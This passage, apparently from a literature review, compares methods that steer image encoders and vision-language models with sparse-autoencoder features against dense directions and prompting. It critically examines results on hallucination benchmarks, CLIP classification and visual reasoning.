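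CNS increased the time per image by 14%, from 3.19 to 3.64 seconds, and memory use by 2%. Visual contrastive decoding, an older method that compares the language model's word probabilities for a clean and a noisy image, doubled the time. CNS is faster because it repeats only the encoder's computation.

### Letting the question choose the features

The encoder never receives the question, so CNS would treat the photograph of the sheep in the same way whether the user asked about a dog or about the weather. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronEye*, instead edit the visual tokens at layer 8 of the language model, where the question is available too. Their method has six steps:

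1. They train an SAE on the visual tokens at that layer, using images and questions from the dataset VQAv2.
2. A vision-language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, names each feature from the patches that activate it most. A clustering algorithm then sorts the features into 64 groups by the meaning of their names. One group covers people, for example, and another clothing.
3. A small trained network, the router, reads the question and picks five groups.
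4. For each group, the method adds up its features' activations on every patch and selects the 60 patches with the highest totals.
5. It decodes only that group's features, adjusts them to the question and feeds the result back into the selected patches through an extra attention layer.
6. At layer 20, it weakens the two directions along which the visual tokens vary most, so that the strengthened concepts don't drown out weaker ones.

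This goes beyond steering because Yan and colleagues also train the router and the other added parts, which have 107 million weights in total, on 5,000 questions. The original model and the SAE stay frozen.

They evaluate it on visual reasoning and not on POPE or CHAIR, so there is no direct evidence that it reduces object hallucination. The main benchmark, CV-Bench, has questions about counting, depth, distance and spatial relations. The ablations on Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the gains come from (accuracy in per cent):

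| Version | CV-Bench | Distance questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.5 | 76.2 |
| Added parts trained without the sparse edit | 76.5 | 69.8 |
| Dense attention layer, no SAE features, with step 6 | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| Features in random groups, without step 6 | 78.6 | 76.6 |
| Features grouped by concept, without step 6 | 80.9 | 84.0 |
| Complete method | 81.6 | 85.7 |

The random groups are a good control because they keep the SAE and nearly all the rest of the method, changing only whether the groups correspond to concepts. With random groups, the gain almost disappeared. The dense version kept less than a third of it. Grouping features by concept therefore seems to matter, at least for questions about distance.

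On LLaVA-1.6-7B, NeuronEye raised accuracy by 12.1 points for spatial relations but lowered it by 8.3 for counting and 3.3 for depth, leaving an overall gain of 1.4. Its headline gain of 8.3 points for Qwen on BLINK's multi-view questions is hard to interpret, because the unedited model and seven of the eight competing methods all scored exactly 55.6%, as if they were giving the same answer to almost every question. NeuronEye may have raised the score mainly by making Qwen's answers vary.

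The dictionary also reflects the everyday photographs it was built from, and accuracy on medical images fell from 65.3% to 63.1%. Generating answers took about 20% longer and needed 42% more memory.

### Steering towards truthful answers inside the language model

SSL, the method that Hua and colleagues applied too strongly in the InstructBLIP example, looks for features that track hallucination in general instead of particular objects. They collected LLaVA-NeXT's activations as it wrote object names in captions, using equal numbers of real and invented objects. One SAE feature was active much more often for real objects and another for invented ones. SSL adds the first feature's direction ("faithful") to the visual tokens and subtracts the second's ("hallucinatory") from the words the model has already written, scaling both to the length of each token's vector. CHAIR-S fell from 29.6% to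 25.2% in LLaVA-NeXT, from 49.4% to 41.1% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 45.4% to 38.5% in InstructBLIP. F1 on POPE hardly changed, by between −0.2 and +0.6 points.

*SAVE* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) uses 10,000 yes/no questions about present and absent objects to choose a feature to steer. It picks the one whose activation frequency differs most between right and wrong answers, then strengthens it while the model processes the input, but not while it generates text. CHAIR-S fell from 31.2% to 21.4% in LLaVA-1.6, from 34.2% to 28.0% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 40.0% to 20.2% in Qwen2-VL. Adding more features made the result worse. In LLaVA-1.6, steering the best three together gave 30.2%, close to the 31.2% without steering. The paper attributes this to noise from the extra features. Another possibility is that three directions at the same strength add up to a much larger edit.

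In medicine, a model's score can improve even as it hallucinates more. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) steered models that write reports on chest X-rays, zeroing features that seemed to cause errors and doubling ones that seemed to prevent them. For the model RadVLM, the quality score GREEN rose from 27.7 to 28.8. Across the 3,314 test reports, missed findings fell by 654, but false findings rose by 1,112, or 21%. GREEN divides the number of correct findings by correct findings plus errors, so recovering a missed finding raises the score more than adding a false one lowers it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the outcome as more complete reporting with some repetition. On a second dataset, total errors fell by 713.

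A model can also avoid inventing an answer by declining to give one, and *Dr. No* steers whether the model declines. POPE accepts only yes or no as answers, so it could not measure the benefit of declining.

### What changes with the place of the edit

Among the methods that edit inside the language model, NeuronEye's edit depends on the question, while SSL and SAVE push along the same directions whatever the user asks. The advantage of SSL and SAVE over an encoder edit is that they can act on the model's tendency to guess, which may have little to do with the image.

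The fastest methods also work inside the language model. SSL, which only adds fixed directions, takes negligible extra time. The radiology method runs SAEs at four layers for every generated word and still adds less than 5%. SAVE took 11% longer than the unedited LLaVA-NeXT, close to CNS's 14%. The practical advantage of an encoder edit is that the model can reuse the edited tokens for any number of questions about the same picture.

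The side effects differ more. Editing the language model too strongly can disrupt its output. At layer 8 of LLaVA-1.6, a strength of 1.5 worked, but 3 made the model output blanks or requests for more information about the image. Milder edits can reduce detail or knowledge. SSL lowered GPT-4o's rating of the detail in LLaVA-NeXT's answers from 6.0 to 5.3 out of 10, and SAVE lowered LLaVA-1.6's score on MM-Vet's knowledge questions from 33.6 to 30.5, although its total score rose. When Yan and colleagues ran both methods on CV-Bench, accuracy fell slightly, from 78.5% to 77.6% with SSL and to 77.9% with SAVE.

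### Whether the chosen features deserve the credit

| Method | Random control for the steering | Settings compared on the test benchmark | More "no" answers | Shorter captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNS | No | Probably | No | Lengths not reported |
| NeuronEye | Yes, random groups | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| SSL | No | Yes | Not reported | No |
| SAVE | Yes, random features | Yes | No | Yes, in LLaVA-NeXT |

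SAVE has the clearest control experiment for steering a single feature. Park and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.6 with five random features and got an average CHAIR-S of 31.0%, almost the same as the unedited model's 31.2%. The chosen feature gave 21.4%, and a feature linked to wrong answers gave 38.0%, so the effect clearly depends on which feature is steered. There is less support for calling the chosen one a "visual understanding" feature, since that label is based only on the feature being more active when the model answers correctly.

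SSL needs such a control more than any other method here. Hua and colleagues tested random features only for telling real objects from invented ones, not for steering. They also took both directions from layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT and used them at other layers and in other models. There is no reason to expect coordinates in one language model to match those in another, yet the largest drops in CHAIR-S came in the two models the SAE was not trained on. Reversing both directions increased hallucination in all three models, so the drops aren't just what any disturbance would cause. But reversing a random direction might also reverse its effect on hallucination.

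Tuning probably inflates several of these results. SAVE uses different settings for LLaVA-1.6 on each benchmark: a strength of 15 at layer 24 for CHAIR, 10 at the same layer for POPE, and 5 at layer 20 for MMHal-Bench, a set of open questions. With the POPE setting, CHAIR-S would have been 29.4% instead of 21.4%, which removes most of the gain. SSL also chose its strengths, and NeuronEye its layer and number of groups, by comparing results on the benchmarks used for their headline results. Moving NeuronEye's edit from layer 8 to layer 12 lowered CV-Bench accuracy from 81.6% to 78.3%, just below the unedited model. Only the radiology study fixed its settings on separate validation reports before testing.

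The gains on POPE don't come from answering "no" more often. CNS changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's overall share of "yes" answers by less than two points on each set. Park and colleagues report that among the answers SAVE corrected in LLaVA-NeXT, 37 changed from "yes" to "no" and 41 from "no" to "yes". In Qwen2-VL, however, SAVE made "yes" answers more common. On the adversarial set, their share rose from 85% to 90% for real objects and from 11% to 20% for absent ones, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. SAVE had halved the share of this model's captions with an invented object, so a method can greatly improve CHAIR results while nearly doubling false "yes" answers to direct questions.

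Caption length matters most for SAVE. In the paper's efficiency test, LLaVA-NeXT generated 174 tokens with SAVE and 215 without it, a 19% drop, while CHAIR-S fell by 18%. Length can't easily explain the whole improvement, because CHAIR-I also fell, from 9.0% to 7.0%. But length can have a strong effect, as with a competing method in the same comparison that reached a CHAIR-S of 21.4%, better than SAVE's 28.0%, with only 60 tokens. SSL's captions were about as long as the originals in both LLaVA models and 11% longer in InstructBLIP. For CNS, the best evidence comes from AMBER, a benchmark that also measures how many of the real objects a description covers. Coverage rose from 51.0% to 52.4% while the share of descriptions with hallucinations fell from 36.4% to 34.7%, so CNS didn't reduce hallucinations just by making the model describe less.

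## Comparisons with prompting and with directions found without an autoencoder

Two simpler alternatives to SAE steering are using directions computed from ordinary activations and changing the prompt. The most direct test on an image encoder inside a vision-language model is the one on 100 LLaVA features described earlier, where Pach and colleagues found that SAE features did much less damage than differences in means but inserted the concept slightly less often. The other comparisons use CLIP as a classifier, turn edited vectors back into pictures, or edit the language model instead of the encoder.

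### Steering CLIP with the help of similar images

VS2 amplifies every feature the SAE finds in an image. In *Beyond Interpretability*, another version of the VS2 paper, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) also test VS2++, which takes its direction from similar images:

1. DINOv2 finds the 50 training images most similar to the test image.
2. CLIP guesses a class for each of them. Images with the most common guess form the positive group and the others form the negative group.
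3. The method averages the SAE's feature values within each group, subtracts the negative average from the positive one, and decodes the difference into a steering vector.

The dense alternative skips the SAE and subtracts the groups' average CLIP embeddings. Chatzoudis and colleagues also ran both methods with the neighbours' true labels in place of CLIP's guesses, to see how much better grouping would help. A third method simply mixes the test image's embedding with a weighted average of its neighbours' embeddings. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

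| Dataset and encoder | CLIP | Neighbour average | Dense, true labels | VS2++, true labels | Dense, guesses | VS2++, guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/32 | 61.07 | 76.43 | 81.85 | 81.95 | 77.22 | 77.11 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 63.96 | 69.78 | 84.12 | 85.40 | 78.97 | 79.14 |
| CUB-200, ViT-B/32 | 51.76 | 58.32 | 56.42 | 58.84 | 47.89 | 52.81 |
| CUB-200, ViT-B/16 | 55.06 | 60.65 | 61.51 | 61.91 | 53.95 | 57.02 |
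| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 56.64 | 72.53 | 80.38 | 73.27 | 74.06 | 72.12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 61.08 | 67.84 | 84.07 | 81.55 | 76.79 | 76.92 |

VS2++ beats dense steering in four of the six rows with true labels, and in four of six with guessed labels. Several of these differences are tiny. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32 and true labels, VS2++ classifies ten more images correctly out of 10,000.

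The two methods are more alike than their descriptions suggest. Because the decoder is linear, decoding a difference between average feature values gives the difference between average reconstructions. Apart from the strength settings,

dense vector = mean(x₊) − mean(x₋)

VS2++ vector = mean(x̂₊) − mean(x̂₋) = dense vector − (mean(e₊) − mean(e₋))

where + and − mark the two groups. VS2++ therefore steers along the dense direction, minus whatever part of it the SAE fails to reconstruct. Chatzoudis and colleagues call this selective amplification, but no step in it picks out individual features, and it can add features that are inactive in the test image.

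The formula helps explain where VS2++ loses. Its largest deficit, 7.11 points, is on Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32, where the SAE leaves about half the variance unexplained. The deficit shrinks to 2.52 points with ViT-B/16, whose SAE reconstructs that dataset better. On CUB-200 with guessed labels, the filtering seems to help, since dense steering lowers accuracy with both encoders while VS2++ raises it. The SAE may be removing misleading detail, or the filtered vector may just be a milder edit. Comparing the methods over a range of strengths would distinguish these explanations.

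Most of the improvement over VS2 comes from the neighbours, and much of it depends on how well DINOv2 finds similar images. With ViT-B/32, averaging the neighbours without an SAE or any steering reaches 76.43% on CIFAR-100, almost as much as VS2++ with guessed labels, and does better than VS2++ on the other two datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, the best setting for this average gave no weight to the test image's own CLIP embedding.

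### Features for reconstruction and features for classification

Chatzoudis and colleagues attribute the difference between VS2 and VS2++ to a "reconstruction-vs-task saliency gap". An SAE learns whatever features help reproduce the embedding. If backgrounds vary a lot between photographs, a feature for grass greatly reduces the squared error, even though grass may not help identify the species of the bird standing on it. Features for the small markings that distinguish species may reduce the error only slightly but help more with identification. VS2 amplifies both kinds of feature by the same factor.

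This account is plausible, but VS2++ is weak evidence for it. The method's largest gain over ordinary CLIP is 21.44 points, on CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16 and true labels. Dense steering, which has no features to select, gains 20.16 points in the same setting, so the VS2++ result can't show that feature selection was what was missing.

Chatzoudis and colleagues got an even larger gain by giving the method the correct class of each test image. For each class, they averaged the features of the ten images that CLIP classified most confidently, then steered every test image with the average for its true class. Accuracy exceeded 90% on all three datasets and was highest on CIFAR-100, at 97.5%. The dictionary does contain directions that separate the classes, as they conclude, but a dense average of the same ten images would also give such a direction, and they did not test one. Some class directions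 were also close to one another. On CIFAR-100, the average cosine similarity between two classes was 0.23, but it was 0.91 between beetles and cockroaches, so steering towards one would do little to rule out the other.

A more direct test is to train the SAE with class labels, using the term described earlier that pulls feature values towards their class average. This should make the features more useful for classification. It raised VS2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32 from 64.52% to 70.64%. In the other five combinations of dataset and encoder, the change ranged from a loss of 0.20 points to a gain of 0.49. The gap may well exist, but adding the term noticeably narrowed it in only one of the six combinations.

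The paper also compares VS2 with SpLiCE, which describes an embedding as a sparse mix of 10,000 word directions and so needs no trained dictionary. SpLiCE scored 55.57% on CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32, nine points below VS2. But SpLiCE replaces the embedding with its approximation, while VS2 keeps the original, so it is fairer to compare SpLiCE with plain SAE reconstruction. That method uses a learned dictionary and scored 58.22%, 2.65 points above SpLiCE.

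### Tuning the prompt at test time

CLIP has no instructions to follow, so prompting it means changing the text that describes each class. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) does this automatically. For each test image, it makes 63 altered copies and adjusts the numerical embedding of the prompt over four steps, so that CLIP's predictions on the copies become more confident. C-TPT adds a term that keeps the confidence realistic, and Diff-TPT gets its copies from an image generator. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ViT-B/32. The ensemble row presumably averages over several caption templates, as is common with CLIP:

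| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 61.07 | 56.64 | 51.76 |
| Ensemble | 63.66 | 61.39 | 51.54 |
| TPT | 64.09 | 62.77 | 51.83 |
| C-TPT | 64.86 | 63.20 | 52.54 |
| Diff-TPT | 63.04 | 61.60 | 52.80 |
| VS2 | 64.52 | 58.14 | 52.69 |
| VS2 with ensemble | 65.48 | 62.79 | 52.47 |

Chatzoudis and colleagues' claim that VS2 matches or exceeds prompt tuning is fair for CIFAR-100 and CUB-200, but on Tiny-ImageNet VS2 trails the three tuning methods by 3.5 to 5.1 points. It also trails the ensemble by 3.3 points, and the ensemble takes about as little compute as an intervention can. Adding steering to the ensemble still gains 0.9 to 1.8 points, depending on the dataset, so the two are better seen as complements.

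VS2 needs much less computation than TPT. The paper reports that TPT takes 16.6 times as much computation as ordinary CLIP, and this understates the difference, because the CLIP baseline re-encodes 100 class descriptions for every image. A normal user would encode them once and store the result, and TPT would then take over a thousand times as much computation per image as CLIP. But VS2 needs an SAE trained on unlabelled images from the same dataset, whereas TPT needs only the test image.

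### Edits that survive being turned back into a picture

An edit can greatly raise a feature's value without corresponding to anything an image could show. Gu and colleagues test for this by decoding the edited vectors into an image, re-encoding the image, and checking whether the feature is still raised. Their comparison covers 128 CLS features of DINOv3, with five photographs of North American birds per feature.

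The dense method pushes each patch token along the gradient of the CLS feature. The SAE method replaces this gradient with the blend of patch-feature directions described earlier. Both edit the same patches just before the encoder's last block, and both edits have the same total length, given below as a percentage of the combined length of the image's patch vectors. The blend in the table uses 256 patch features, and the last column is the mean squared difference from the image decoded without an edit:

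| Edit length | Direction | Change in target feature | Change after re-encoding | Change in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Gradient | 180.9 | 28.7 | 0.0046 |
| 1% | SAE blend | 50.7 | 12.6 | 0.000039 |
| 3% | Gradient | 342.5 | −18.5 | 0.055 |
| 3% | SAE blend | 99.8 | 33.9 | 0.00033 |

At 3%, the gradient edit raises the feature by 342.5 inside the encoder, but the resulting picture contains less of the feature than before. The example pictures show that this happens because strong gradient edits change the lighting and colours of the whole image until it becomes incoherent. The SAE blend instead gradually turns a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots.

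At 1%, though, the gradient still has more than twice the effect of the blend after re-encoding, 28.7 against 12.6. Comparing edits of equal length is not very fair, because the encoder's last block amplifies the gradient edit far more, and by the end of the encoder that edit has changed the patches about nine times as much as the blend has. Comparing edits with similar results is more informative. The blend at 3% leaves the feature raised by 33.9 and the gradient at 1% leaves it raised by 28.7, but the blend changes the image only about one-fourteenth as much. Gu and colleagues also matched the two methods by their effect on the target and found that the blend disturbed other CLS features less, provided the blend contained more than about 32 patch features.

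The blend is a filtered gradient that keeps only the parts along selected decoder directions. When Gu and colleagues selected the 128 patch features to which the target was most sensitive, regardless of activation, 96% of them were inactive in the patches being edited, and steering with them broke down at lower strengths. Selecting features that were also active in the image made the edit more stable and more selective. This is a good argument for using an SAE, because a gradient can't show which concepts the image already contains.

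The more familiar dense direction, the difference between the averages of images with high and low values of the feature, barely moved the target before or after decoding. This result may be specific to the set-up, because the mean difference is the same for every image, whereas both other methods compute a new direction for each one. A fixed SAE direction would have been a closer comparison.

The test is also biased toward edits that the image decoder can draw. LLaVA's language model receives the edited vectors directly, without a decoded picture, so the large effect inside the encoder could still carry over to its answers. The study shows that gradient edits explain a feature poorly because they push vectors outside the range that ordinary images produce, but it doesn't show that they would steer a vision-language model less well.

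### Instructions against vectors learned from text

*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison with written prompts. Its method edits the language model, and its SAEs were trained without images. Gan, Fu and colleagues extracted directions for ideas such as counting and spatial relations from the text-only models on which PaliGemma2 and Idefics3 are built, then added them to the vision-language versions.

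The directions come from 20 short sentences per idea, as Gan and colleagues explain in a summary of the work. In "The cat is on the table", for example, the marked word is "on". They turned these sentences into vectors in three ways:

- The SAE method finds the features most active on the marked words, has a language model discard irrelevant ones, and averages the remaining decoder directions.
- Mean shift subtracts the average activation of the other words from that of the marked words.
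- The probe is a linear classifier trained to separate the two kinds of word, and its weights serve as the direction.

For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o wrote 30 instructions for each idea. One was to pay close attention to the relative positions of objects. Gan and colleagues kept the instruction that worked best on 500 to 600 training questions, and used the same questions to choose a layer and strength for each vector.

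They then applied these choices to five other datasets. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over PaliGemma2 with 3 and 10 billion parameters and Idefics3 with 8 billion:

| Dataset | Task | Prompting | SAE | Probe | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A | Spatial relations | +0.2 | +7.5 | +6.3 | +6.3 |
| What'sUp-B | Spatial relations | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +3.8 |
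| BLINK | Locating objects | +0.7 | +2.8 | +1.0 | +3.8 |
| CLEVR | Counting | +2.7 | +16.9 | +9.9 | +19.6 |
| Super-CLEVR | Counting | +0.9 | +1.9 | +1.5 | +4.3 |
| Average | | +1.0 | +6.0 | +3.9 | +7.6 |

Mean shift outperformed the SAE in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. It also needs only the 20 sentences, while the SAE method also needs a trained dictionary and a second language model to check the features. For this purpose the dictionary was not worth the extra work, although it does show which features make up the direction.

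CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, accounts for much of the average gain. Without it, the gains are 3.3 points for the SAE, 4.6 for mean shift and 0.7 for prompting. In the 2026 conference version, Gan and colleagues highlight the largest single result, a 34.2-point gain that took Idefics3 from 59.8% to 94.0% on CLEVR. All three kinds of vector raised that score by at least 24 points. Idefics3 evidently could already count these shapes and was failing for some other reason that many different vectors might correct. A random vector would have been a useful control, but the main results don't include one.

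The search also covered fewer options for prompting, with 30 instructions compared with 96 combinations of layer and strength per vector. The vector methods also allowed a choice, on each new dataset, of whether to edit the image tokens, the text tokens or both. These differences favour the vectors, but they probably don't account for a gap of several points.

The more important limitation is that the prompts asked the model to interpret the image more accurately. An instruction to look carefully at positions can't add information that the model failed to extract from the picture, so it unsurprisingly rarely helped. Gan and colleagues didn't test prompts that tell a model what to mention or leave out, which is a much easier task for a prompt.

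Their colour demonstration is closer to the edits in the rest of this literature. They gave the 10-billion-parameter PaliGemma2 a plain yellow-orange image and added a "red" SAE direction from the text-only model to the image tokens. As they increased the strength of the edit, the most likely colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The intermediate orange suggests that the edit combined with the colour in the image instead of forcing the word "red", though one colour is a small sample.

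### Dense directions and SAE features inside LLaVA

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, derived steering directions from images. For pairs of ImageNet classes, they subtracted one class's average activation in LLaVA-NeXT's language model from the other's and added the difference to all image tokens. GPT-4o-mini then scored the model's answers for coherence and for how far they had shifted toward the new class.

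Steering with these dense directions worked well and blended the target concept into the original scene. A picture of hay bales steered towards "pizza" became a picnic outdoors. Two lions steered towards "backpack" became two people in lion costumes at a moderate strength, and two people wearing backpacks at a higher one. Steering was most effective in the early layers. Erasing the image tokens after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the answers, so the model seems to have moved most of the relevant image information into the text tokens by then.

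Rajaram and colleagues then looked for a small set of SAE features whose weighted sum approximates each dense direction. About 20 features steered almost as well as the original. Those with positive weights tended to activate on images of the new class, and those with negative weights on images of the old one. Even a simple class like "pizza" therefore corresponds to a combination of features in this dictionary, which may be one reason clamping a single feature often falls short. Finding these combinations required the dense direction as a target, and therefore the class labels too. The SAE's contribution was to break down a direction that already worked into readable features.

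The two studies disagree about directions built from text. Rajaram and colleagues also built directions from the class names alone, and these steered no better than random vectors. The unaligned version of VISTA failed in a similar way. The disagreement may be partly due to which tokens the vectors changed. When Gan and colleagues added mean-shift vectors for spatial relations to the text tokens, accuracy on their main benchmark rose by 7.3, 4.0 and 6.7 points in the three models. Adding vectors to the image tokens alone changed accuracy by +2.7, −0.7 and +3.3 points. The test had 150 questions, so the smaller changes amount to a few answers. Directions learned from text may help a model process the question more than they change how it represents the image. The colour demonstration doesn't fit this explanation, since it edited only image tokens, but it used a different model and a much simpler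 concept.

### An encoder trained to follow text

In CLIP and DINOv2, a written prompt can't influence how the encoder processes the picture. Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, changed this by adding trained layers to DINOv2 through which its patch tokens can draw on a text prompt. Each new layer's output passes through a gate that starts at zero:

z′ = z + tanh(g) · attention(z, text)

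The encoder therefore behaves exactly as before at first, and training gradually opens the gate. The original weights stay frozen, and the additions have 21 million parameters. Training used 2.28 million image-phrase pairs, and the task was to mark the patches that each phrase refers to.

To test this system, SteerViT, Ruthardt and colleagues digitally added small objects to photographs of six kinds of scene. Given the words "fruit bowl" and a photograph of a kitchen containing one, for example, the model had to find another kitchen with a fruit bowl. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Ordinary DINOv2 scored 43.7% and SteerViT 96.0%. Naming the wrong object reduced SteerViT's score by 48.3 points, so the text does direct it. The prompt names the object to look for, which helps explain why SAM3, a model built for finding named objects, came close with 93.3%. The task was much harder on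 unaltered photographs from another benchmark, where SteerViT's first result was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 9.6% for DINOv2.

SteerViT accepts any phrase, even one with no matching feature in an SAE dictionary, and nobody has to name thousands of features. But it needs a large labelled dataset. It draws attention to things already in the picture, whereas clamping an SAE feature can add new ones. Ruthardt and colleagues mention one hybrid, TEVI, which uses a caption to decide which SAE features of CLIP's final embedding to suppress. Their main benchmark includes no SAE method.

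### Evidence from language models

Research on text-only language models has compared SAEs with prompting more thoroughly. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answers while still following the user's instruction in fluent English. Wu and colleagues found that asking the model to include the concept worked much better than steering with SAE features.

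In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench treated SAEs unfairly because it relied on automatically written feature labels. They instead matched features to the tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. They then discarded features with a poor output score, the measure that Arad and colleagues introduced, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used the same strength for all of them. SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters, but still did not match prompting.

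The improvement depends on labelled data, which removes one of the main attractions of an SAE. Keeping the best 50 matches also means testing concepts for which the dictionary has a good feature, and it may not have one for the particular concept a user has in mind. In the SAE's favour, Jørgensen and Hansen fairly point out that prompting has an advantage because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. LLaVA was also trained to follow instructions, so the result may well carry over to what LLaVA mentions in its answers. It has little relevance to CLIP, which can't follow instructions.

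Prompting would be less attractive if users could tell in advance which SAE features steer cleanly. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested 300 features in each of four language models, measuring whether each feature pushed the output in a consistent direction across contexts and how many other features it disturbed. It then tried to predict both from properties that can be measured without steering, such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to others and which features tend to be active with it.

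Duan's method predicts clean features better than simpler methods based on how often or how strongly a feature activates. On new texts, the features it predicted to be clean were better on both measures in GPT-2. They were more consistent in Pythia and disturbed fewer other features in Llama, but the benefit in Gemma was only partial. The most useful property varied from model to model, so anyone screening features in an image encoder would first have to steer a sample of them to learn which properties matter there.

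### What a prompt changes and what an encoder edit changes

Prompting LLaVA to mention a pencil doesn't change its visual tokens, so it can mention one even when nothing in those tokens indicates a pencil. Raising the pencil feature changes the visual tokens but not the question. If the answer then mentions a pencil, that is evidence of how the language model responds to the feature's direction. Prompting can't provide this evidence, so it can't replace steering when the aim is to find out what a feature does.

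Prompting is the obvious alternative when the aim is to control the answer. Someone who wants LLaVA to leave knives out of its descriptions can simply ask it to, without an SAE. None of the studies covered here compares clamping an encoder feature in LLaVA with a plain instruction on the same pictures. SAUCE is compared only with methods that retrain the model, and VISTA only with other SAE methods. Given the results on AxBench, an instruction would probably work better if the only criterion were whether the word "knife" appears.

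A better test would also include questions that depend on the knife without naming it, such as whether a toddler could safely sit at the table. A model that only leaves out the word still has the knife in its visual tokens and might answer no. If an encoder edit has removed the evidence, the answer should change to yes. That change would show that the edit worked, but the answer would be dangerous in a product, which is a reason to be careful about recommending such edits as filters.

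A full comparison would also include a dense direction and the controls that the one-word test lacked. Researchers would have to tune the strength of every edit and the wording of the instruction on separate images. Gan and colleagues did much of this for the language model, but none of the studies covered here did it for the image encoder.
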